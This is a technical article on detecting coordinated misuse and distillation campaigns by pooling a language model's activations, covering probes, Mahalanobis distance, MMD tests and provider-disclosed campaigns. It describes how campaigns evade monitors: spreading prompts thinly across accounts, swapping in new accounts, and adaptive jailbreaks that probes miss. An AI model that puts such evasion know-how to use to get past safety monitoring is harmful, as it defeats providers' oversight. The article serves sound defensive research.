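# Detecting emerging attack campaigns from shifts in a language model's activations across its traffic

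## Why watch the traffic as a whole

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that offer large language models receive prompts from millions of people and programs. A small part of that traffic is misuse, such as requests for help with hacking, fraud or weapons, or attempts to copy the model. Most defences check one prompt or one conversation at a time. A newer idea is to detect campaigns by pooling the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, across many users' prompts. The provider compares the pool with data from ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm can go off even if no single prompt in the pool looks harmful. Statisticians have studied how to spot a small change in a large stream of data for about a century, much of that time for use in factory production. The few direct tests of this kind of detection on activations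 date from 2026.

### Activations, probes and campaigns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an internal list of numbers (a vector) for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Each of these vectors is called an activation. Prompts that are similar in subject or form tend to produce activations that lie close together, so activations can serve as a compact description of what people are asking for.

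A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score, such as how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so a probe adds little computation. Operators usually pick a threshold and flag every prompt that scores above it. This filter's false positive rate is the fraction of benign prompts it flags.

A campaign is a set of many related misuse requests by one actor or group, often spread over many accounts and days. The attack share, written ρ, is the fraction of all prompts that belong to the campaign. Simple calculations assume that all other prompts are benign, although real traffic always contains some unrelated misuse.

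### Two ways to use the same score

Suppose a service receives 100 million prompts a day and an attack campaign sends 100,000 of them, so that ρ is 0.1%. A probe scores every prompt. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 2 for attack prompts. The probe is reasonably good, since given one prompt of each kind, it ranks the attack prompt higher about 92% of the time.

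Suppose the provider flags every prompt that scores above 3.09. One in a thousand benign prompts scores that high, as do about 14% of attack prompts. The filter catches about 13,800 attack prompts, misses more than 86,000, and flags roughly 100,000 benign ones, so only about one in eight flagged prompts belongs to the campaign. Raising the threshold would flag fewer benign prompts but miss more of the attack, and lowering it would do the opposite.

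| Threshold | Attack prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 50,000 | 2.3 million | 2% |
| 3.09 | 13,800 | 100,000 | 12% |
| 4.00 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 42% |

The service is fictitious, but a false positive rate like this is realistic. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its new defences against the extraction of its models' reasoning wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Even half that rate, 0.05%, would produce 50,000 false positives a day on 100 million daily prompts.

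The provider can also do something much cruder with the same scores and average them over the day. The campaign raises the average by ρ times 2, which is 0.002. Nobody would notice that on a chart. But an average over so many prompts hardly fluctuates by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of prompts, or 0.0001 here. The shift is therefore about 20 standard errors, far beyond anything chance would produce. With N for the number of prompts and μ for the gap between the attack and benign means, the size of the shift in standard errors is

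z = ρ × μ × √N

These results hold only if ordinary prompts are independent and keep coming from the same distribution, so that only the campaign changes the average. Real traffic does not meet these conditions. If 1% of users adopt a new, harmless use that scores 0.2 higher on average, the day's mean rises by the same 0.002 and triggers a false alarm. Collecting more prompts does not help, because a larger N reduces the chance error but not the drift. If the benign average normally varies by 0.01 from one day to the next, the campaign's effect is a fifth of that variation, and a shift of 20 standard errors is not good evidence of a campaign.

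A middle course is to count the flags. On an ordinary day the threshold of 3.09 produces about 100,000 of them, give or take 316 by chance. The campaign adds about 13,700, or 43 times the chance variation, so in this example the count is a clearer signal than the average score. The count is also less sensitive to shifts in the benign average, which would have to rise by about 0.04 to produce as many extra flags. That is some twenty times the shift that would mimic the campaign in the overall average. A change in the spread of benign scores could still produce that many. The threshold can therefore help detect campaigns, but this signal is lost if reviewers take up the flags one by one, close most of them as probable errors, and don't investigate the 14% increase from the day before.

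A campaign of a given size is harder to detect on a larger service. An attacker controls how many prompts to send, but not their share of the traffic. For a campaign of n prompts, ρ equals n/N, so the shift in standard errors becomes n × μ / √N, which falls as N grows. The same 100,000 prompts would move the average of a service with a billion prompts a day by about 6 standard errors instead of 20. This is one reason to divide traffic into smaller groups before testing it.

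### Campaigns that providers have disclosed

Providers have published the most detailed figures on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor covertly distils them. The counts below are the providers' own, taken from real traffic, and can include only the campaigns that somebody noticed.

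According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

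The same disclosure gives an example of a prompt that reveals little on its own. The user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business customer might write that. Anthropic explains that the operation became apparent because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. A classifier that judged each prompt separately would have no good reason to block any of them.

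The volumes reported by the autumn were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the total of the three campaigns in the February disclosure. It also attributes over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

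On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller operation that tried to extract the hidden reasoning its models write before they answer. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity was low on 1 July and grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users fitting the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when the company said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

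The operators spread some of these campaigns far more thinly than others. The table divides each campaign's disclosed volume by accounts and days. The last column shows how far each campaign would move the fictitious service's daily average, assuming that one exchange counts as one prompt and that the attack prompts again score 2 on average.

| Campaign | Volume and period | Accounts | Prompts per account per day | Shift in standard errors |
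|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak (Anthropic) | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 850 | 600 |
| Moonshot's relay (Anthropic) | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | 5 to 6 | 6 |
| Xiaomi (Anthropic) | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 | 4 |
| Reasoning extraction (Johnson) | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 | 2 | 1.6 |

Detecting Alibaba's operation hardly requires subtle statistics, because an account that sends 850 requests a day is busy enough for a provider to examine on its own. The campaign against OpenAI sent only two prompts per user per day, fewer than many ordinary people send, so volume would not have exposed any single account. The pooled average would have missed it too, because the campaign would have shifted that average by only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone produces a shift at least that large about one day in eighteen. Counting flags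 would have done somewhat better, since the campaign would have raised the count by about 3.5 times its chance variation. On these numbers, watching all the traffic together is not a reliable way to detect a campaign that is both small and thinly spread.

The two middle rows look more promising, but the assumed score is least believable for them. Moonshot, by Anthropic's account, was silently forwarding requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude and showing them Claude's replies. Xiaomi replayed conversations and coding sessions from users of its MiMo models. Much of that traffic was ordinary people's questions, and a probe for harmful content might well give it the same scores as everything else. Alibaba, in contrast, inserted a fixed instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. This gives millions of prompts a shared trait that ordinary traffic lacks,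 and what a pooled test can find depends on such a trait as much as on volume.

Other kinds of misuse can be just as hard to detect from one conversation. The September report describes an app studio in China that used Claude to run the personas on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The operator's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product. Anthropic says the monetization and the deception "were not visible from inside any exchange". A monitor would have had to notice that one operator was running thousands of supposedly separate people.

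Some dangerous requests produce little traffic. Another case in that report is a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. One customer of a reseller drafted it with Claude in about an hour. The reseller's other customers, more than a dozen, were not involved, but together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. No test on pooled traffic would pick out an hour of one person's work. To catch such a request, the provider still has to judge the conversation itself or know who the customer is.

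The phase that matters most for early warning falls between these extremes, when an attacker is still looking for a method that works. Anthropic reports that one lab sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The defences rejected the vast majority, and the lab then built a larger attack on the techniques that had succeeded. Thousands of rejections together are evidence that somebody is looking for gaps in the filter, even though each one, judged alone, looks like the filter working. Automated attacks can defeat classifiers that judge single interactions, but they leave many flags behind, so researchers including Davies and colleagues (2026) have called for monitoring whole batches of interactions. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* quotes their call and responds with a test on a model's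 hidden states (its activations).

### How the providers say they found them

The published descriptions of detection are short and mostly concern accounts and networks. In February Anthropic listed classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that look for distillation patterns in the traffic, along with tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It did not explain how these work or whether the classifiers read text or activations. For DeepSeek, it described synchronized traffic across accounts, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors.

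The September report describes much the same approach. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in proxy networks, and tries to trace them to an organization before acting, so that it can remove the whole group at once. It uses separate classifiers to look for extraction attempts. The Alibaba case shows why Anthropic acts on groups. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the company had, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

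OpenAI has not made public what first alerted it in July. Johnson writes that the company "first spotted" low-level activity on 1 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of the month, but investigators could equally have worked out that date afterwards from stored records. The difference matters for judging how fast such detection is. If OpenAI noticed the activity when it began, it watched the campaign grow for almost four weeks before fully stopping it, but if investigators worked out the date later, the alarm may have come late in the month and the response may have been quick. The company told Johnson that it would share nothing further, "for security reasons".

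A later document, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the company investigates campaigns by looking for links between accounts in the features of their requests and of the accounts themselves, and acts against whole clusters when it finds a violation. The scale is thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, up sharply over the summer. The document doesn't say how many legitimate requests are blocked by mistake, so outsiders cannot judge how much this enforcement harms ordinary users.

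That September, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, also published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which names six companies and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. It advises American providers to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Its specific suggestions concern usage: how much an account consumes relative to its subscription, whether a new account immediately uses the maximum, and whether the throughput is that of a large enterprise. It also urges providers to share information with each other, because the companies deliberately divide their work among several models, cloud platforms and resellers. A provider that pools all its own traffic may therefore still see only part of a campaign.

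As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic and OpenAI caught these campaigns with account data, network data and classifiers. None of these descriptions of detection includes a test on pooled activations, but providers have good reason to keep their methods quiet, so one could be running such a test without disclosing it. The disclosed campaigns are therefore evidence that the problem exists, but not that this solution works.

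The argument for adding activations is that attackers can change much of what those methods depend on. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some third-party aggregators, which pass requests from many customers to many models, automatically obscure their users' metadata. Attackers also replace banned accounts and payment cards with new ones. The request itself is harder to disguise because the attacker has to ask for what it wants, and the activations depend on the request, whichever account sends it. An attacker can reword its prompts, but making tens of thousands of them resemble ordinary traffic in every respect while still extracting the same capability is more work than opening another account.

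Distillation also exposes a weakness in the fictitious example. The data-analyst prompt is not harmful, so a probe trained to recognize harm might give it a score of 0, the benign average. Then μ is zero, and no amount of this traffic would move the day's mean. The campaign would still appear in the activations as a dense cluster of near-identical requests where ordinary traffic is sparse. To detect that cluster, a detector has to keep more of each activation than a single harm score.

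## Turning prompts into activation vectors

A model with 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long produces about 188 million numbers as it processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A detector that pools traffic stores a few dozen numbers per prompt, or just one. Its builders pick a layer and a token, rescale the vector and usually compress it, losing information at each step. If an attack differs from ordinary traffic only in the lost information, the detector can't find it, even with more traffic.

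### From a prompt to a data point

Most detectors read a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a layer in the middle of the model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares probes on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and tests each probe on public datasets left out of its training data. One dataset consists almost entirely of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The probe on the last of the 32 layers classified 63% of it correctly, but a probe six layers earlier classified only 14% correctly. The layer made little difference on plainly worded harmful requests, where every probe caught around 90%.

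Early layers can reveal more about a prompt's source than about what it asks for. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) compares a middle-layer probe with an early-layer one. Given one harmful and one benign prompt from the same benchmark, the middle-layer probe ranked the harmful one higher 93% of the time, and the early-layer probe did so 64% of the time. But the early-layer probe was better at telling apart two collections of harmless prompts.

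Reading more layers keeps more information. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. Detectors usually read the running total that each layer passes to the next, but He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, got consistently better results by reading what the layer's components add to that total.

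A layer produces one vector per token, but the detector needs one per prompt. The simplest option is to keep the last token's vector, since the model has read the whole prompt by then. However, shifting the position by even a few tokens can greatly change how many attacks are detected. Chat software adds fixed tokens after the user's message to open the model's reply. When Fomin moved the probe from the end of the message to the last of these tokens, four positions later, the share of email-borne attacks it caught fell from 71% to 29%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share caught rose from 43% to 65% with the same move.

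Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on one position, but it dilutes the signal from a short passage. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts otherwise full of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these, compared with 14% of short attacks. The design they selected, which takes the highest average over any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. But taking the highest score of any single token can cause many false alarms, and one such probe flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Taking a maximum also works better for scores than for vectors, because there is no single "highest" vector among the tokens. A detector that stores vectors could keep the one from the passage where a probe scores highest, but it would then depend on that probe.

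The detector then normalises the activations, because some coordinates vary far more than others and would dominate any distance. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both of which must come from the reference sample, the stored traffic believed to be benign. Centring each new window on its own mean would erase the shift the detector is meant to find. Some systems instead scale every vector to the same length, which discards its magnitude. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports broadly similar magnitudes for benign prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety measures, but also small, consistent differences at particular layers and positions. Scaling vectors to equal length would remove some of these differences.

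The detector can then compress the vector by principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the direction in which the reference vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. Keeping the first 64 directions reduces 4,096 numbers to 64. However, this discards the directions in which ordinary traffic barely varies, which are where a campaign would stand out most. Suppose benign prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction and a campaign's prompts sit 1 unit away, a gap of ten standard deviations. PCA may still drop that direction because its variance is tiny. As a precaution, the detector can store one extra number, the length of the part of the vector that PCA left out.

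The last and largest reduction is to a single number, the score from a linear probe. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, so any difference perpendicular to the weight vector doesn't affect the score.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, measured some of these losses. Doda's probes reduce the vector to 64 learned directions and compute a score from those. In three open models, the 64 directions captured only 2% to 4% of the squared length of the average difference between benign prompts and the jailbreaks that the probe missed. Random directions would capture about 1.6% (64 out of 4,096). A PCA with the same number of directions captured 12% to 34%, but still lost most of it. Doda fitted the PCA on a balanced mix of harmful and benign prompts, and one fitted only on ordinary traffic might keep less.

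### Distance from ordinary traffic

A common measure of how unusual one vector is compared with a reference sample is the Mahalanobis distance. With x for the new vector, m for the mean of the reference sample and Σ for its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the distance is

d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)]

Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary traffic varies little. Take two coordinates with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is farther because one coordinate is high while the other is low, which is unusual for this distribution.

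The main statistical argument for compressing the activations first is that the formula needs a good estimate of Σ, which takes a lot of data in high dimensions. With 1,000 reference prompts and 4,096 coordinates, there are at least 3,097 directions in which the sample does not vary. The estimated variance in those directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be applied. Having somewhat more samples than dimensions is not enough either, because the estimate still greatly underestimates the variance in some directions. For normally distributed data, estimating Σ from 8,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions roughly doubles the average squared distance of a new benign prompt. In 64 dimensions, the same number of samples inflates it by less than 1%.

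The other remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, add a small constant to every variance so that none is close to zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates the amount of shrinkage from the data. Its vectors have only 15 coordinates, but it uses shrinkage because its calibration sample is also small. Shrinkage has a drawback similar to PCA's, because it gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary little.

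A large provider has enough prompts to estimate Σ across its whole service, but it may have too few for one language, one customer or one new product. The distance also treats ordinary traffic as a single cloud around one mean, and more data can't fix that. Real traffic is closer to many clusters, such as coding, translation and role-play. A campaign's prompts could fall in the empty space between them, near the overall mean, and get an unremarkable distance. The kernel tests in the next section do not assume a single cloud.

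### Activations, probe scores or sentence embeddings

A probe score is the easiest signal to store and interpret. It may also be the strongest signal for a familiar harm, because training has identified the relevant direction in the activations. But a probe is tuned to the harms in its training data, so one trained on harmful content could easily miss the data-analyst prompts described earlier.

The fuller activation vector can reveal an attack that nobody has trained a probe for. *Revisiting JBShield* gives a small example of a detector that measures how far a prompt lies from legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful. The study's jailbreaks, generated by automated search, were far from both groups. But activations also carry topic, language, format and much else unrelated to misuse. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which public dataset a prompt came from using last-layer activations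 alone, and it was right 89% of the time.

The third option is a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate and usually smaller model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It requires an extra model run per prompt, but it stays the same when the provider updates its main model. Such an update changes the activations and makes the old reference sample unreliable. Kulkarni (2026) found in *Latent Adversarial Detection* that probes do not carry over between models either. Outside researchers can also compute embeddings without access to a company's model, which helps explain why so much of the evidence on batches of prompts relies on them.

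Few studies directly compare activations with text embeddings, and Fomin's shows little advantage for activations, even though they come from the model under attack. Average similarity was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets for text embeddings, compared with 0.751 and 0.662 for activations. Fomin calls the difference larger in activation space, but these figures put it at about 0.09 for both. The comparison also tested telling sources apart rather than finding attacks. For now, the clearest advantage of activations is that the model already computes them.

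### How well hidden states separate attacks

Several 2026 studies report that a model's activations (its hidden states) separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. All but one of the experiments in this part used benchmark or synthetic prompts rather than real traffic, and all assessed prompts or conversations individually.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight open models, including one with its safety training removed and one that isn't a transformer, the usual design for language models. At each layer, they summarised every prompt in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifiers scored high in all eight models, even at early layers. Most of the jailbreaks were instructions for the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and such prompts look distinctive to human readers too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports accuracies of 97% to 99% for prompt classifiers on three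 diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Its test prompts came from the same data as its training prompts.

Liu and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, the activations of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts and moved towards the harmful region only as the model wrote its reply. Their system follows the reply token by token, comparing its Mahalanobis distances from typical benign and typical malicious prompts. When the result stays suspicious for three steps, a language model reads the text and judges whether it is an attack. The combination stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 attack types and four open models, with a false positive rate below 1.5% on benign prompts. A pooled detector that stores only prompt activations would miss signs that appear only in the reply.

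Attackers who know about the detector can make their prompts harder to detect from activations. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreaks adapted to the defence become effectively inseparable from benign prompts at any single layer, and proposes tracking how a prompt's nearest benign neighbours change from layer to layer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptively attacked ones, which all scored below the threshold. A campaign of such prompts would therefore not increase the number of flagged prompts.

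Unlike the other studies, Kulkarni used some real conversations. The study measured how far the activations travelled over a conversation, on the theory that they move more when an attacker builds trust and then changes course. This measure raised detection from 76% to 94% on synthetic conversations. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, detection reached only 47% to 71%, even when the training data included examples from it.

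#### What the probes have learned

A probe can score highly on a benchmark without having learned to recognise harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell one malicious dataset from one benign dataset and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually got over 95%. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. Most of the errors disappeared when the language model also rephrased the sentences, so the probes had largely learned the phrasing of the malicious dataset.

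Wang and colleagues' probes also did badly on harmful prompts from collections they had not trained on. Two later studies tested the same collections and got much better results. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each probe detected from the last token. The first two rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the third gives the range for three models, including that one.

| Study | Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench |
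|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one malicious and one benign dataset | 42% | 29% |
| Fomin | 16 other datasets | 98% | 65% |
| Doda | a general safety training set | 99–100% | 96–100% |

The table suggests that Wang and colleagues' worst results come from narrow training data rather than from missing information in the activations. The models identified more than 96% of the harmful prompts when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. The studies also differ in other ways, though, so the table can't isolate the effect of training data.

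Broader training does not remove the problem, though. Fomin trained and tested a probe on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe ranked a malicious prompt above a benign one 99.6% of the time. When the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%, and it fell by 8 to 17 percentage points on three other models. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or removing the directions that identify datasets, closed almost none of the gap.

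Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, a threshold chosen to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in another benchmark. He and colleagues trace many false alarms in biology and chemistry to single technical terms, and they reduce these false alarms by flagging a conversation only when several passages look suspicious.

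Doda's study shows that a probe can also miss evidence when it is applied at the wrong token. Its last-token probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside a jailbreak template. Where Doda could locate the original request within a missed prompt, the same probe always fired on those words, but the signal had faded by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A model of how the 64 PCA coordinates change from token to token caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless set.

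The phrasing and format that mislead a probe can help a pooled detector, which looks only for a change in the mix of prompts. If a campaign sends one template tens of thousands of times, the shared phrasing and format are evidence that the prompts have a common origin. But a popular new app that sends harmless prompts from a single template would produce the same pattern.

### Systems that already read activations

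At least two companies run probes on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. A linear probe scored every exchange while the model was writing and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier. Together they would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

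The probes require little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

Both systems judge one interaction at a time, but they already compute most of what a pooled detector would need. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, a 5.5% referral rate would send 5.5 million exchanges to the second classifier. A provider that saved the scores could track that daily count or the whole score distribution.

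### Storing and protecting the vectors

Storage needs grow quickly if you save more than scores. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 100 million prompts a day, 1,000 tokens per prompt, 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number.

| Stored for each prompt | Size per prompt | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, one layer | 8.2 MB | 819 TB |
| One vector from each of 46 layers | 377 KB | 38 TB |
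| One vector from one layer | 8.2 KB | 819 GB |
| 64 PCA coordinates | 128 bytes | 13 GB |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 0.2 GB |

A large company can afford to store one vector from one layer for each prompt, though the vector takes up more space than the text of a typical 1,000-token English prompt, which is about 4 KB. A provider could keep the text and recompute the activations later, but it would have to run the model again. Developers make different choices even for training data. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer, because this speeds up experiments. They report that Cunningham and colleagues recommend regenerating activations during training, which makes sense for probes that read many layers.

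Compression saves space, but if the provider later finds that its 64 directions miss an important kind of attack, it cannot recover the rest of each vector from the stored coordinates. One compromise is to keep full vectors for a random sample of prompts and compressed ones for everything else.

Activations also need protection, because anyone who has the model and a stored vector can test a guess about the prompt by running the guess through the model and comparing the resulting vector with the stored one. Vectors from every token would reveal more than a single average, and a single probe score would reveal very little. Kramár and colleagues removed personal data from the user traffic they used for training and testing, which is easier to do before computing activations than after. It makes sense to protect stored vectors much like the prompts themselves, with encryption, restricted access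 and a deletion date.

The detector's requirements conflict with some of this. A Mahalanobis distance requires only the mean and covariance of the reference sample, so the provider can delete the individual reference vectors after computing those. Kernel tests compare individual points, so the provider must keep at least a sample of them. To trace an alarm to the accounts behind it, the provider must also keep some link between vectors and accounts, which is the most sensitive part of the record. The provider should also protect the reference data and the PCA directions, because an attacker who had them and could run the model could check in advance which prompts blend in with the reference traffic.

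## Comparing a batch of traffic with a benign reference

A campaign of near-identical requests changes the distribution of a window's activations, even if it leaves the average harm score unchanged. A two-sample test can detect this change by computing a single number that measures the difference between the window and a reference sample. The detector raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold that benign windows rarely reach.

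Comparing average scores is a simple two-sample test, but it detects only differences in the average. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) presents maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions.

### How MMD works

MMD starts from a kernel, a function that takes two data points and returns a measure of their similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

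k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly it falls. For a window with m prompts x and a reference sample with n prompts y, the standard estimate is

MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. The first term is the average similarity of two different prompts in the window, and the second is the same average for the reference sample. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a window prompt and a reference prompt. If both samples come from the same distribution, prompts are on average as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own, and the terms cancel apart from chance. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *A fast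 and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes.

For example, if the samples are {0, 1} and {3, 4} and σ is 1, each sample has one internal pair, with a similarity of exp(−½), or 0.607. The four pairs across the samples have similarities of 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, which average 0.039. MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.13.

The first two terms leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Including it would raise the result to 1.53 and make two samples of the same traffic look different on average. Leaving it out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true value. For two benign samples the true value is zero, so the estimate is often slightly negative.

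The data-analyst campaign shows what MMD adds to a harm score. Suppose two ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.3. A campaign prompt and an ordinary one also average 0.3, but the campaign's prompts are almost identical to each other, with a similarity of 1. At an attack share of 5%, about one pair in 400 within the window consists of two campaign prompts. These pairs raise the first term from 0.3 to 0.30175, while the other two averages stay at 0.3, so MMD² is 0.00175. At a 10% share, it would be four times as large, 0.007, because MMD² grows with the square of the attack share.

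Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied MMD to language models from the customer's side. In what they call Model Equality Testing, they compared the outputs of a commercial service with those of a reference model to find out whether the provider had quietly altered the model. They found MMD tests powerful for this.

#### Choosing the bandwidth

The result depends heavily on σ. In the tiny case, with σ = 0.1, even neighbouring points have a similarity near zero, so MMD² is also near zero. With σ = 100, every pair has a similarity above 0.999, MMD² is 0.00085, and the test does little more than compare the two means.

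Most users set σ with the median heuristic, which takes the median distance between all pairs of points. In the tiny case, this gives σ = 2.5 and MMD² = 0.86. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calls the heuristic a reasonable default for high-dimensional data, although the bandwidth it gives is only at the border of the range that the paper's main theorem covers. The heuristic is not guaranteed to be the best choice, and *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) examines simple cases in which it fails.

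Setting the bandwidth to the median distance can make a campaign hard to detect. The median distance is typical of two unrelated prompts, and prompts from a shared template lie much closer together. Two prompts at a quarter of the median distance have a similarity of 0.97, barely less than two exact copies, so the test hardly distinguishes a template sent a thousand times from a thousand people asking about the same subject. A bandwidth four times narrower would lower that similarity to 0.61, and the similarity of two unrelated prompts to almost zero. Since nobody knows beforehand how tight a campaign's cluster will be, a detector can average several kernels with different bandwidths.

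#### Setting the threshold

An MMD² of 0.00175 means little until the provider knows how much the estimate varies by chance. The most common way to measure this is a permutation test, which *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes. The test pools the two samples, shuffles the labels that record which sample each point came from, and recalculates MMD². After many shuffles, the provider sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, for a false positive rate of 5% of benign windows.

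The tiny case has too little data for this. Four points can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, which give values of 1.13, −0.48 and −0.65. The real division gives the largest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three. With four points in each sample there are 35 divisions, so the chance falls to one in 35. This is the smallest sample size that brings it below 5%.

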